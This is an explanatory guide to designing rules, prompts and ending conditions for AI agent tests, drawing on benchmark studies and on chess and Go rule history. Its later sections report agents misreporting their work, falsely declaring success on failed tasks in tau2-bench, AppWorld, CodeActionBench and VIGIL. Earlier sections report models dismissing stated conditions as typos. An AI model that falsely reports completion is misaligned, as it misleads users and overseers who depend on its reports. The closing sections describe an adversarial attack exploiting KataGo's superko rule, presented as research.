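A model can also answer as if an unusual condition were the usual one. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) took 30 popular riddles and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In a classic riddle, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The answer is that Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so the answer is just that Monday is three days after Friday.

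Nine language models answered 84.9% of the real riddles correctly but only 50.7% of the altered ones. A group of 100 people answered 50.5% of the real riddles correctly and 80.5% of the altered ones. Looking for a trick caused 90.8% of the models' errors on the altered riddles.

Memorisation seems to explain much of this. The researchers gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked it to continue word for word, and some models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost exactly. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve it and the less likely it was to solve the altered version.

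People had little trouble with the wording that misled the models, so asking a colleague whether a prompt is clear can't replace testing it on the model. The size of the effect is less certain for current use, because none of the models used their extended reasoning modes, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's performance fell much less than the others'.

Extended reasoning doesn't reliably help. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, built a set of 164 altered mathematics problems and puzzles called ReasoningTrap. They wanted to separate models that missed a condition from those that noticed it and went their own way. To do this, they had another model read the start of each answer's reasoning and judge whether it had taken in the altered condition. Their main measure counts accuracy only among the answers that had:

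$$\text{p-pass@1} = \frac{\sum_k p_k \,\mathbb{1}[\hat a_k = a_k^*]}{\sum_k p_k}$$

Here $p_k$ is 1 if answer $k$ shows that the model understood the condition and 0 if not, $\hat a_k$ is the model's answer and $a_k^*$ is the correct one. With its reasoning mode on, Qwen3-235B understood the altered condition in 97% of its puzzle answers but got only 38% of those right. With the mode off, it understood the condition in 86% of answers and got 74% of those right. The longer reasoning gave it more opportunity to revert to the familiar puzzle.

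The models' reasoning shows how this happens. One puzzle involved a pair of "permanently infertile" rabbits, whose number never changes. A model decided that the phrase must mean temporarily infertile and gave the Fibonacci sequence, the answer to the well-known version. Another puzzle said outright that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem, and the model assumed this was a typo. Jang and colleagues call this input distrust. They also found that some models kept reinterpreting a plain question and others attended to only part of it, usually the end or the most striking part.

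One remedy is to tell the model that the text contains no typing errors and that it must follow the instructions. Jang and colleagues tried three wordings of this on Qwen3-32B. The best raised its accuracy on altered competition problems from 33% to 45%, still well below the 75% it scored on the originals. Cutting the reasoning short raised accuracy on the altered problems to 54% but lowered accuracy on the originals to 31%, so it's a poor general fix.

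Reasoning helped, by contrast, in a test of instructions that go against training habits. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) has 1,012 questions of eight types, half in Chinese and half in English. Some ask for code without comments, some for ten pieces of advice with no list or paragraph breaks, and some for a fixed number of wrong answers. The best model, OpenAI's o3 at its high reasoning setting, scored about 76% in both languages. On the English questions, the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B scored 54%, and the version without reasoning scored 40%.

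Both results can be right. These instructions mostly say plainly what the output should look like, so a model that checks its draft can catch a stray comment or bullet point. In an altered puzzle, the unusual condition is part of a text the model recognises, and more reasoning gives it more chances to explain the condition away. All of these models are now old, so the percentages matter less than the practical lesson of testing with the same reasoning setting as the real task.

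### Knowing a rule and playing well under it

Even a model that accepts a rule may be unable to use it well. This is easiest to see in chess, where a program can check whether a move is legal separately from whether it is good. In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a network of the type used in language models to predict the moves of Stockfish, a leading chess program. The training data contained about half a billion positions but no statement of the rules. The researchers left out certain unusual positions, such as boards with three white queens, and then tested the network on them.

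The network still played mostly legal moves in unusual positions. It chose a legal move in every ordinary test position, in at least 96% of positions in most of the unusual sets, and in 90% of positions on extreme boards with up to 15 white knights. The quality of its moves fell much more. It matched Stockfish's first choice in 56% of ordinary positions, about 30% of those with extra pieces, and 2% of those with many knights.

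Two chess variants show a similar split. Chess960 shuffles the pieces behind the pawns at the start but keeps the usual goal. Against opponents on the chess site Lichess, the network earned a rating of 1571 at Chess960, about the same as its 1550 at standard chess. In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing them all. The network still played legally about 96% of the time, but its rating was only 1178, better than about 8% of players.

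This network takes only the board as input, so nobody could specify the new goal to it, whereas KataGo receives the ruleset as a separate input. The network also struggled when the goal was familiar. In a tournament against weakened chess programs, it won 45 of 250 Horde games as Black, with the new goal, and 31 of 250 as White, with the usual goal but an army of pawns.

Language models can recite a rule without keeping track of the game. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a study of simulated races between AI developers, the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct recalled the rules correctly 97.4% of the time but was much worse at tracking the state of the race. Some models also play badly under ordinary rules. Rada and Lisý had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 play Connect Four against a moderately strong search program, and each lost all ten games. A poor result under an altered rule therefore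 means little unless the model has also been scored on the familiar version.

A tester can separate these causes by asking the model to restate the altered rule and apply it to one small case. The tester should do this in a few extra runs, because the questions draw attention to the rule and could change the result of the real test. If the model can't restate the rule, it has missed the rule, and the prompt should state it more prominently or more plainly. If the model restates the rule but treats it as a mistake, the prompt should say that the rule is intended. If the model applies the rule correctly to the small case but still plays badly, it needs practice or a program that tracks the state for it.

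### Why a model seldom discovers an altered rule for itself

Testers sometimes leave an altered rule out of the prompt and expect the agent to pick it up from what happens. This works badly as a way to tell an agent the rules, but it can be a fair test of learning. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), for example, includes a game in which stealing a colleague's lunch, rather than working hard, leads to promotion, and the agents have several episodes to find that out.

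In *SCIGAME*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could discover scientific laws from measurements. They took 20 well-known laws and 24 relations from papers published between April and September 2026, and made an altered copy of each by changing coefficients or exponents, or by making the inputs interact in new ways, while keeping the units consistent. An agent saw measurements from a simulated experiment and had to submit a formula. Under the strict standard, the formula had to predict unseen cases accurately and match the true formula exactly.

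Nine models, given four measurements and no candidate formulas, recovered the well-known laws in an average of 58.6% of runs, according to the paper's text, but the per-model results in its table average about 52%. Every model scored zero on the altered copies. Letting the agents choose their own experiments barely helped, and the strongest, GPT-6 Astra, reached 1.7%.

Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the models' tendency to fall back on familiar laws, which is probably part of the explanation, but the results on newly published relations suggest there is more to it. The models had little chance to memorise those relations, yet average success still fell from 21.3% on the originals to 8.9% on the altered copies. The alterations seem to have made the formulas harder to identify from four measurements, regardless of what the models remembered. The strict standard is also hard to meet.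 With eight measurements, GPT-6 Astra predicted the altered versions of the new relations within tolerance in 65% of runs, often without finding the exact formula.

Results were very different when the agents could see the altered law. In another version of the task, they received a formula that blended the original law $g$ with the altered one $g'$,

$$G(x;s) = (1-s)\,g(x) + s\,g'(x),$$

and had to use the measurements to decide whether $s$ was 0 or 1. With four measurements, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 95% of runs on the well-known laws and in 95% on their altered copies. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 98.3% and 96.7%. Weaker models still struggled, and DeepSeek-V4 Flash dropped from 91.7% to 48.3%. So a strong model will often accept a rule that contradicts what it knows, provided that someone has written the rule down.

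### When filling the gaps is the right thing to do

A good objection to all this is that people usually want a model to fill gaps by convention. Nobody writes complete instructions, and an assistant that never went beyond the text would be exhausting to use. If a user writes "not" where they obviously meant "now", they want the model to notice. Jang and colleagues accept that suspecting a user has made a mistake isn't wrong in itself, and Fascendini and colleagues discuss the argument that it is reasonable to expect a trick in a question that looks like a riddle.

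*Inverse IFEval* even rewards this kind of independence. One question asks how many televisions two workshops assemble in 20 days if they make 36 and 40 a day. The answer is 1,520, but the options run from 1,516 to 1,519. Zhang and colleagues want the model to point this out instead of picking an option, and models did worst on this type of question. A high score on the benchmark therefore requires both obeying strange instructions and challenging flawed ones. The researchers compare the questions to an IQ test and don't present them as practical tasks.

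The objection holds for ordinary use, where a person reads the result and can clarify what they meant. It is much weaker when a program scores the result, because the program can't detect when a departure from its rules is sensible. The model usually can't tell from the task alone which situation it is in, so it is better to tell it where its conventions stop applying. Training it to give them up would be a mistake, because it needs them most of the time.

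When a model fills a gap in the rules, it is also better to say so. In the *farmers* game, a useful answer would have followed the written rules and added that two rules seemed to be missing. Gemini 2.5 Pro could identify the gap but mentioned it only when asked.

### What the prompt should say

These results suggest that a prompt should state the objective, the rules that depart from custom, whether the list of rules is complete, and what to do when the rules are silent. For the nine-by-nine game of Go at the start, it might read:

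> Your goal is to win this game of Go by any margin. White gets 6.5 extra points. The game ends when both players pass in a row, and a program then counts the board exactly as it stands. Unlike in most games between people, nobody removes dead stones before the count, and this is deliberate. No rules or customs apply beyond these instructions and the ten rules below. If they seem to leave a case open, choose the move that gives you the best chance of winning and mention the gap in your comment.

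The objective comes first because a model will otherwise assume the usual one, as the chess network did in Horde. "Play well" isn't specific enough if the scorer counts only wins, or only points.

Rules that depart from custom need the most care. It helps to name the custom and reject it, since a model told only that "the program counts the board" may still score the game as if the dead stones had been removed first. Adding "this is deliberate" is meant to keep the model from treating the rule as a mistake, though Jang and colleagues' results suggest that it will help only partly. A departure should also stand out, because a model may miss one in the middle of a long paragraph. Rules that match custom can go in a separate reference list, or the prompt can name a published ruleset, so that the few departures are easy to find.

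A tester also has to decide whether to include strategic advice that follows from a rule, such as "Capture stray stones before you pass." KataGo's losses show that a program can have the correct rule and still miss what follows from it. The advice belongs in the prompt if the aim is to get a job done, but not if the aim is to test whether the model can work it out.

The prompt should call the list complete only if it is. If it falsely says so, the model won't make corrections that the tester would have welcomed. A complete list is seldom possible outside games, but the prompt can often settle specific points. For example, it can tell an agent repairing a program that the tests in a certain folder decide the result, that nobody will answer questions, and that it should make the change without asking for approval. The agent can follow ordinary professional custom for everything else.

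The instruction for cases the rules don't cover has to be one the model can follow in its harness. Asking a question is useless if nobody will reply, and the model can't mention a gap if the harness accepts only moves. If neither is possible, the prompt should name a default, such as the published ruleset that settles those cases.

Using a model to review other agents' work requires two further precautions, both from *Phantom Guardrails*. The prompt shouldn't assume that failures exist. It should also require the model to cite the rule and the event for every violation it reports, and a program or person should check those citations.

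None of these experiments combined all four parts in one prompt, so the tester should rerun all three versions of the task with the new wording. This includes the familiar version, because a prompt that warns strongly against following conventions could plausibly make a model worse at tasks where the conventions are right. One of Jang and colleagues' three hints slightly lowered accuracy on the original competition problems, though the drop was within the margin of error.

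## Decide who declares the task finished

A prompt can state exactly when a task ends without saying who applies that rule. In chess, the players can agree to a draw, one can resign, an arbiter can rule on a claim, and checkmate ends the game whether or not anyone has noticed it. A test for AI agents usually relies on one or two of these methods, often only because the harness was already set up that way.

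### When the participants have to agree

Ending by agreement needs no equipment, and it works well when everyone can see that further play wouldn't change the result. It fails when one side thinks they have agreed and the other doesn't.

This happened in February 2002 in the match for the Kisei, one of the top titles in Japanese professional Go. O Rissei, the defending champion, and Ryu Shikun had each won two of the four games needed to take the title. *History of Topics 2002* (2002), the news record of the Nihon Ki-in, Japan's main Go association, describes the end of the fifth game. At around 7:10 pm the players were filling in the last neutral points, which are worth nothing under Japanese scoring. Ryu was on course to win by 3.5 points.

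At move 293 Ryu said, "It's finished, isn't it?" O didn't answer, and they went on filling points. O's move 298 threatened to capture six of Ryu's stones, but Ryu played move 299 elsewhere instead of connecting them. Then he saw the threat and went to take his move back. O told him, "I haven't said anything," meaning that he had never agreed the game was over. Ryu didn't understand. O repeated the remark and asked the game recorder to back him up, but the recorder couldn't confirm or deny it, so O asked for the referee.

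The referee, Ishida Yoshio, conferred for about an hour with representatives of the Nihon Ki-in and the sponsor, the Yomiuri newspaper, and they reviewed the videotape. He then ruled that under the Nihon Ki-in's rules a game continues until both players agree it is over. The tape contained no evidence that O had agreed. O checked that the ruling allowed him to play, then captured the six stones, and Ryu resigned. According to the British Go Association's *26th Kisei*, O also won the next game and kept the title by four games to two.

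Ishida in effect treated silence as a "no", which seems right. O said he had not heard the question. He had suffered from ringing in his ears since 1998, and the tape didn't confirm that Ryu had spoken. The written rules also supported O, since neither player had passed.

Bill Spight, a regular contributor to a Go forum, explains in the thread *Yesterday's rule dispute in Korea* (2019) that until recently Japanese and Korean games normally ended without passes. The players agreed to stop, usually before filling the neutral points. This saved a little time, but the players ended the game with a murmured question, which was less clear than a pass.

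If O had said yes, Ishida would have had to settle a much harder case. Under the official commentary, stones that players put on neutral points after the end of the game are not moves, so O could not have captured anything. Traditional etiquette would also have forbidden the capture. But without any passes, the game would arguably still have been in progress under the written rules.

The Nihon Ki-in's writer blames the Japanese reluctance to count these filling moves as part of the game. At the World Amateur Go Championship, players must keep taking turns until they have filled every neutral point and made every necessary defensive move. The writer thinks professionals would never have this problem if they adopted such a rule. They could still overlook a threat, but Ryu would have known that move 299 counted.

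The same writer points out another weakness of agreement. When a player says the game is over, an opponent who disagrees gives a strong hint to look at the board again. A harness can leak information in the same way. If it asks an agent "Are you sure you have finished?" only when the work is wrong, an agent that has seen the question before can learn that it signals a mistake. Asking every time or not at all is safer.

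### When the participants agree but the rules tell them to continue

People disputed whether the finalists in the 2024 World Blitz Chess Championship were allowed to share the title, though nobody doubted that they had agreed to. Magnus Carlsen won the first two of four games and Ian Nepomniachtchi won the other two. They then played sudden-death games, in which the first win would decide the title, and drew three. Carlsen proposed sharing the title, and Nepomniachtchi accepted.

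Under FIDE's regulations for the event, players who drew a sudden-death game had to swap colours and play again. This procedure "shall be repeated until the first game won by one of the players", with no maximum number of games. Only the FIDE Council could change the regulations, but another clause referred "any circumstance or unforeseen situation not covered in these Regulations" to the FIDE President for a final decision. According to FIDE's report on the event, *World Blitz Championship*, the two players explained their wish to the Chief Arbiter, and the request went to President Arkady Dvorkovich under that clause. He approved it, and FIDE awarded two gold medals and no silver.

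The clause was a poor fit. The regulations specified exactly what the players had to do after a drawn game, so the draws were both foreseen and covered. An instruction to play until somebody wins also seems to cover two finalists who both want to stop, though Dvorkovich's best defence is that no clause mentioned that case. Carlsen argued that exhaustion would have decided any further games. He also told Norwegian television that he could have kept playing, as Chess.com reported in *Carlsen, Nepomniachtchi Agree To Share World Blitz Title, Ju Wins Women's*. The women's final also went to sudden death, where Ju Wenjun won the second game.

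In a poll by the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura, 56% of voters opposed the decision. In *FIDE Introduces Armageddon Rule, Changes World Blitz Championship Format Again*, the Chess.com writer TarjeiJS (2025) attributes the next year's rule change to the backlash. Under the 2025 rules, a match that is level after four games goes to a single deciding game. White gets four minutes, each player bids how little time they would accept as Black, and the lower bidder plays Black (FIDE, 2025). A draw counts as a match win for Black, so the game always produces a winner. Carlsen won the fourth game of the 2025 final, so no deciding game was played. The 2025 regulations kept the President's clause word for word, so a future President could still try to use it in the same way.

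Agreement is therefore a risky way to end a task when other people depend on the result. If one agent writes code and another reviews it, both may agree to stop while the user's program is still broken. If an official can set aside the termination rule, a benchmark has a different problem, because scores that depended on an exception are hard to compare with scores that didn't.

Officials are still useful for cases the rules don't cover, and they can examine evidence that the participants missed. But they are slow, as the hour's wait in the Kisei game shows, and they can rule only on the evidence they have. O also complained that Ryu had taken back an earlier move, but Ishida couldn't tell whether this was true because the camera was directly above the board. Players can also abuse the right to ask for a ruling. FIDE warned in the same 2025 briefing that a player who makes a baseless draw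 claim to gain thinking time should expect to lose the game.

### How an agent's run ends

An agent often works alone, so many harnesses let it declare the task finished. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), a test in which agents write code to control a robot, the agent ends the run by calling a function named `done`, giving a report and stating whether it succeeded. A dedicated action like this is easy for a program to recognise and hard to trigger by accident.

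Some harnesses instead treat an ordinary reply as final if it contains no action. This suits chat models and needs no special instruction, but an agent that pauses to ask "Shall I proceed?" may end its run without meaning to. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, sorted the closing messages of failed runs and counted that question as an honest admission that the task was incomplete, though the agent may equally have expected an answer.

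In customer service tests, a second language model can play the customer, and the harness can end the run when that customer hangs up. This resembles a real call, but a simulated customer that sees only the agent's messages may hang up once the agent reports a refund, even if the refund never went through.

In the remaining method, a program watches for a goal state, such as an open refrigerator, and ends or scores the run without any declaration from the agent. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) classifies ten earlier benchmarks for agents in simulated surroundings, of which four give the agent a stop action and six leave the ending to the evaluator. Detection is quick and consistent, and an agent's confident but false claim to have finished doesn't affect it. However, it works only for goals that a program can detect, and it gives credit to an agent that reached the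 goal without knowing it.

### Agents that declare success too early

*Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) defines premature termination as stopping before the required end conditions are met. An agent may stop early because it has given up, but stopping early and reporting success is more troublesome.

Advani looked for false reports of success in 9,876 public runs of tau2-bench, a customer-service benchmark that checks the final state of a database. In airline and retail tasks, 45–48% of the failed runs ended with the agent asserting something that hadn't happened. The share ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Across all the runs, Advani counted 616 false successes, or about 6%.

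In telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the system's state independently, the share was only 3% of failures. Being checked may have kept the agents honest, but Advani treats this as a hypothesis because telecom was the only domain with such a customer and also differed from the others in other ways.

The rate was higher in AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents use everyday apps and finish by writing "success" or "fail" to a database. Among 1,879 failed runs with a declared status, 75.8% declared success. That figure covers only two of the four agent designs, because the other two always wrote "success" when they finished. It also leaves out 3,120 runs with no status, and the models were old ones such as GPT-4o.

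More recent agents still claim success on tasks they have failed. *CodeActionBench* tested three configurations, with 75 attempts each. The strongest, which used the model Astra, failed 20 times and claimed success in three of those failures. The other two claimed success in 13 of 38 failures and 11 of 41. Astra also claimed success in 54 of its 55 successful attempts, so its claims were useful evidence, but not reliable enough to replace a check.

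A language model used to judge whether a task is finished may miss false claims of success. Advani had five models judge from tau2-bench transcripts whether the agent had completed the task. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, none scored above 0.65 at telling false successes from real ones, even with the full task specification. The agents' confident closing language seems to have influenced the judgments. A simple classifier based on word frequencies did better. When it flagged a tenth of the runs for human review, it caught 72% of the false successes, against 13% for the best judge, although half of its flags were false alarms. The judges were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and others from the same period, so a tester should measure a current model before ruling it out.

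### Agents that carry on after finishing

Late stopping is harder to find, because many harnesses don't record when the agent first reached the goal. Chen and colleagues built a benchmark called VIGIL to measure it. The agents work in simulated houses and see one camera image per step, with no signal that an action has succeeded. To finish, an agent must submit a report with a status such as "success", "fail" or "open". VIGIL then gives two scores:

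$$W = \mathbb{1}[\text{goal holds at the end}]$$

$$B = \mathbb{1}[\text{goal holds at the end, and the agent submitted a matching report}]$$

Two models with nearly the same $W$ had very different $B$. Doubao-Seed-1.8 completed 40.4% of its 1,000 tasks and got credit for 37.1%. InternVL3.5-38B completed 39.9% and got credit for only 17.4%. In 201 of the 399 tasks it completed, InternVL never submitted a report and spent most of the remaining steps moving around the house. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to submit a report in only four of the 577 tasks it completed.

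Agents that reported correctly did so, on average, 0.9 to 1.9 steps after reaching the goal, depending on the model. Allowing a few extra steps would therefore probably not have made many more of InternVL's runs succeed.

Other models did the opposite. Claude Sonnet 4 submitted a report that didn't match the facts in 69.9% of its runs, and GPT-5.4 did in 54.0%. Across the ten models that Chen and colleagues studied most closely, 65–88% of false claims of success came when the agent had made no measurable progress. The agents may have misjudged the scene, or they may have reported "success" to end the run, even though they could have reported "fail" instead.

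Chen and colleagues added two signals to help the agents move, one for an object out of reach and one for a blocked path, but these didn't reliably help the agents stop. Claude Sonnet 4's false reports fell by 23 percentage points, but its runs with no report rose by 8.5 points, and its $B$ improved by only 0.9 points. InternVL's $B$ rose by 1.5 points. The stronger models gained much more, with Gemini's $B$ up 13 points, mainly because they reached the goal more often and already tended to report success when they did.

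### One run with two results

Suppose an agent has to switch on a lamp for a simulated resident. It switches the lamp on at step 6, looks around, and tells the resident at step 11, "The lamp is on." At step 12 the resident thanks it and says goodbye. The harness keeps running, and at step 14 the agent presses the switch again to make sure, which turns the lamp off. At step 15 it submits "success".

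| Event that counts as the end | Step | Lamp | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program detects that the lamp is on | 6 | On | Pass |
| The agent first says it has finished | 11 | On | Pass |
| The resident says goodbye | 12 | On | Pass |
| The agent submits its report | 15 | Off | Fail |

If the purpose is to light the room, the last row is correct, because the resident is sitting in the dark. If the purpose is to test whether the agent can find and work a switch, stopping at step 6 is fair, but an agent that flicked every switch in the house would also pass.

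Ending the run later can also turn a fail into a pass. A programming agent might announce that it has fixed a bug, then run the tests, find a mistake and correct it before submitting. A harness that stopped the run at the announcement would score the broken version. In AppWorld, Advani found runs where the agent resumed work after writing its completion message.

Chen and colleagues rescored whole sets of saved runs in a similar way, giving every run a final report of "success". InternVL's $B$ rose from 17.4% to 29.1% and Qwen3-VL-32B's from 18.9% to 28.9%, though their actions in the house were unchanged. The other eight models' scores fell, and for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.4 the researchers took this as confirmation that the models' original reports didn't match the facts. But the drops come entirely from one type of task, in which the agent must report whether something is open, closed,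 on or off, and "success" is never the right answer. On all the other tasks, claiming success can't lower $B$, because an unfinished task scores zero whatever the agent reports. Training or choosing an agent on $B$ alone would therefore not reward it for admitting failure.

### Setting the ending for an agent

Most agent tests should use a dedicated submit action, with a program that checks the state at that moment. The prompt should state that nothing else the agent writes will end the run, whether the agent can continue after submitting, and which statuses the program accepts. In VIGIL's tasks about the state of an object, RoboBrain2.5-4B scored zero because it reported only "success" or "fail" and never "open" or "on". The object was nevertheless in view at the end of 94.4% of its runs.

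Ending the run by detection makes more sense when the goal is hard to reach by accident and the agent's own judgement isn't part of the test. If a simulated customer ends the run, the customer should be able to check the result, as in the telecom tasks. For ambiguous cases, *SHIELDA* (2025), a framework for handling agents' errors, recommends that the agent put off stopping, check again or pass the decision to a supervisor. The supervisor needs access to the actual files or database, because rereading the agent's closing message adds little information.

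The log should record when the goal was first met, when the agent declared the end, and the state at that point. The tester can then count false claims separately from tasks the agent finished without declaring the end. Runs that reach a move or cost limit need their own category, because the agent may not have had the chance to declare the end. *CodeActionBench* counts these runs as missing claims, not wrong ones.

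## Set a limit on play that makes no progress, and say what score it gives

Agreements, claims and submit actions end a task only if somebody wants to stop. A chess player with a small advantage may move pieces back and forth for hours, hoping the opponent gets tired, and an agent may keep running the same failing command. The task designer needs to set a limit for such cases and decide what score a run gets when it reaches that limit.

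### How chess kept revising its limit

In chess, the fifty-move rule lets a player claim a draw after each side has made fifty moves without a capture or pawn move. The rule goes back to a book Ruy López published in 1561. Later writers preferred other numbers, such as 24 or 60.

Captures and pawn moves are a good measure of progress because players can't undo them. A captured piece never returns, and pawns only move forwards. The 16 pawns can make at most six moves each, and 30 pieces can be captured, so the count of moves without progress can restart at most 126 times. Any fixed limit on the number of moves between restarts therefore guarantees that the game will end.

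Players once believed that fifty moves were enough to win any winnable endgame. Early in the twentieth century, analysts found exceptions, and in 1928 FIDE began allowing such endgames twice the number of moves they theoretically needed. Analysts thought that a rook and bishop might need 66 moves to beat a lone rook (the true maximum is 59), so players got 132. In 1952 FIDE changed the allowance to 100 moves, provided the players agreed to it before the game. It didn't name the endgames, so that the rule would also cover new discoveries. In 1984 it listed three of them in the rule, including one that analysts had shown five years earlier to need slightly fewer than fifty moves.

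During the 1980s, the computer scientist Ken Thompson used a chess computer called Belle to find many more endgames that took over fifty moves to win. The winning moves often looked random, even to experts. In 1989 FIDE replaced its list of exceptions with six types of endgame and allowed 75 moves for each. By 1992 it had returned to fifty moves for every position.

The endgame of two bishops against a knight shows how these changes affected players. Analysts in 1851 thought the side with the knight could draw, but computers showed that the bishops generally win. They may need 66 moves to capture the knight or give checkmate. Under the 1984 rule, a defender who held out for fifty moves could claim a draw, because this endgame wasn't on the list. From 1989 the same position was a win, and in 1992 it became a draw again.

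FIDE was probably right to stop making exceptions for long wins. In 2006 Marc Bourzutschky and Yakov Konoval found a position in which a queen and knight need 517 moves to force a winning capture against a rook, bishop and knight. In 2021 Bourzutschky found a longer win, with eight pieces and 584 moves. A rule that allowed for every theoretical win would have to change whenever a computer search found a longer one, and tournament players would have to sit through endgames that almost none of them could win. A flat limit turns some theoretical wins into draws, but players know the limit in advance.

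Exceptions can still work if organisers announce them in advance. The American federation, US Chess (2020), lets a tournament director allow more than fifty moves in certain positions if the details are posted before the first round.

### Draws that a player has to claim

In December 2024, on the opening day of the World Rapid Championship in New York, Hikaru Nakamura put the German grandmaster Alexander Donchenko in check on move 128, according to Onmanorama (2024). Donchenko's only legal reply was to block with his rook, which Nakamura would then have captured, giving checkmate. Instead, Donchenko stopped the clock and called the arbiter because he remembered that the last capture was on move 78. The arbiter checked the count in her notebook and confirmed the draw.

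Donchenko also had to make his claim before touching a piece. Under FIDE's *Article 9*, a player who touches a piece in order to move it loses the right to claim on that move. If he had touched his rook first, he would have had to move it and would have lost. The strength of Nakamura's position didn't affect the claim. US Chess states in its own rules that a valid claim stands even if the opponent can show an immediate checkmate.

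A player who forgets to claim gets no such protection. At the 2001 Armenian Championship, Gevorg Haroutjunian could have claimed a draw against Smbat Lputian from move 136. He played on, made a mistake and resigned on move 142, when he could still have claimed the draw.

A second limit applies even if neither player claims a draw. FIDE makes the game a draw after 75 moves by each side without a capture or pawn move, unless the last of those moves gives checkmate. Because the count can restart only 126 times, this keeps every game under 10,000 moves. Under the American rule, the director "may" declare a draw at that point but doesn't have to. The federation's latest summary of major rule changes, US Chess (2026), lists no changes to the draw rules.

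The draw claim at fifty moves protects a player who wants to stop, and the automatic draw at 75 protects the tournament when neither player does. With only the automatic limit, Nakamura could have won his game against Donchenko on the next move.

Software often treats the fifty-move draw as automatic, with no claim needed. In a computer-chess forum thread titled *FIDE 2023 rules says, that 50 move rule needs player claim*, one participant writes that, as far as they know, no program for running matches between chess engines follows FIDE's procedure. These programs declare the draw at fifty moves because supporting claims would mean extra work for everyone who writes engines or interfaces. The participant also says that spectators already complain when two engines drag a game out for another fifty moves. This is one person's account, but a tester can easily check a given harness. If it has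 no automatic draw at fifty moves and accepts only moves, a language model can't claim the draw, and its games will continue to the seventy-five-move limit.

### Wins that take too long

An endgame tablebase is a database that gives the result of every position with only a few pieces left, assuming perfect play. Its builders start from every checkmate, then find all the positions from which a player can force checkmate in one move, then in two, and so on. Complete tablebases now cover positions with up to seven pieces, including the kings.

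Some tablebases ignore the fifty-move rule, so they list a position as won even when the defender can hold out long enough to claim a draw. Chess players call this a cursed win, or a blessed loss from the defender's side. A programmer who scores games with such a tablebase will award wins for positions that the defender could draw under the written rules.

Other tablebases account for the rule. *Syzygy endgame tablebase probing*, a manual page for the chess programming library python-chess, describes a function that rates a position for the player to move. It returns 2 for a win, 1 for a cursed win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a blessed loss and −2 for a loss.

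Even this function can give the wrong score for a game, because it assumes that the last move was a capture or a pawn move, so the count starts at zero. For Donchenko's position it would return −2, an ordinary loss, because checkmate was one move away. The board doesn't show that fifty moves had already passed. To score the game correctly, a program needs the count as well as the position, so a harness that saves and resumes games has to save both.

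In correspondence chess, players send each other their moves. Its international federation has let players use a tablebase to claim a win or a draw since 2014, at first with up to six pieces and since 2020 with up to seven. The fifty-move rule doesn't apply to these claims. The 517-move position has seven pieces, so it is a win by correspondence but a draw at the board if the defender survives long enough to claim it. Both rules make sense, because players at a board need protection from exhaustion, while correspondence players would gain nothing by playing out 517 moves when anyone can look up the result.

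### Repeated positions in Go

Go has no equivalent of chess's fifty-move rule. Nearly every move adds a stone, so a game can continue forever only if captures keep bringing back the same positions. The rules therefore either forbid the move that repeats a position or assign a result to the repetition.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two versions of superko, the ban on recreating an earlier position. Positional superko considers only the stones on the board, while situational superko also considers whose turn it is.

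| Rule | What counts as a repetition | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Simple ko | The board as it was just before the opponent's last move | The move is illegal |
| Positional superko | Any earlier board | The move is illegal |
| Situational superko | Any earlier board with the same player to move | The move is illegal |
| KataGo's simple-ko setting | The third occurrence with no pass in between | The game ends with no result |
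| Chess, third occurrence | The same player to move, with the same possible moves | A draw, if a player claims it |
| Chess, fifth occurrence | As above | An automatic draw |

The differences matter in a sequence that Go players call "sending two, returning one". Suppose White has a single stone inside Black's area. White adds a second stone beside it, Black captures both with one stone, and White then captures that stone. This returns the board to its starting position, with one white stone.

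Simple ko allows White's last move, because the board had two white stones just before Black's capture and now has one. Positional superko forbids the move because it repeats an earlier board. Situational superko normally allows it, because it was White's turn on that earlier board and now it is Black's.

Under simple ko, the players could therefore repeat this loop indefinitely. KataGo's maintainers prevent this by also ending normal play when a player passes in a situation where that player has already passed. In the example, Black has no reason to answer White's recapture and passes. If White repeats the sequence, Black's second pass ends normal play, and the game moves on to scoring or to the clean-up stage.

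This is also why the maintainers declare "no result" only when neither player has passed between the repetitions. Otherwise a losing player could repeat the sequence a few times and cancel the game.

KataGo's documentation describes simpler solutions. Many Chinese tournaments prohibit sending two and returning one, and some computer tournaments score a long cycle as a win, loss or draw according to how many stones each side has captured. KataGo's maintainers prefer a general condition because a ban on one pattern would miss similar ones, such as a version with three stones. FIDE's lists of endgames had the same problem.

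### An attack that used the superko ban

Tseng and colleagues found that an opponent could exploit the superko ban. They trained a new adversary against a KataGo network from December 2023, which had already trained for a year partly on positions from the ring attack. The adversary won 91% of its games against this network at 512 visits per move, and training it took 6% as much compute as training the network.

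*Positional adversarial training*, a web page that accompanies the research, describes one of the games. By move 24 KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98%. From move 206 it repeatedly offered the adversary two stones for no reason, which did no harm at first. On move 344 it did so next to a group of the adversary's stones that should have died. The adversary took the two stones. KataGo needed to capture one back, but positional superko forbade it because the capture would have recreated an earlier board. Two moves later the group was safe. The same thing happened on the other side of the board, and the adversary won by 10.5 points.

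A rule mismatch explains these losses no better than it explained the early passes. KataGo had trained with superko, and its network receives an input that marks the moves superko forbids. The gift wouldn't have helped KataGo even without the ban. Tseng and colleagues acknowledge that the attack works less well when KataGo searches a lot. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, copied it successfully against KataGo at one visit per move, but several human attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed because KataGo never offered the stones.

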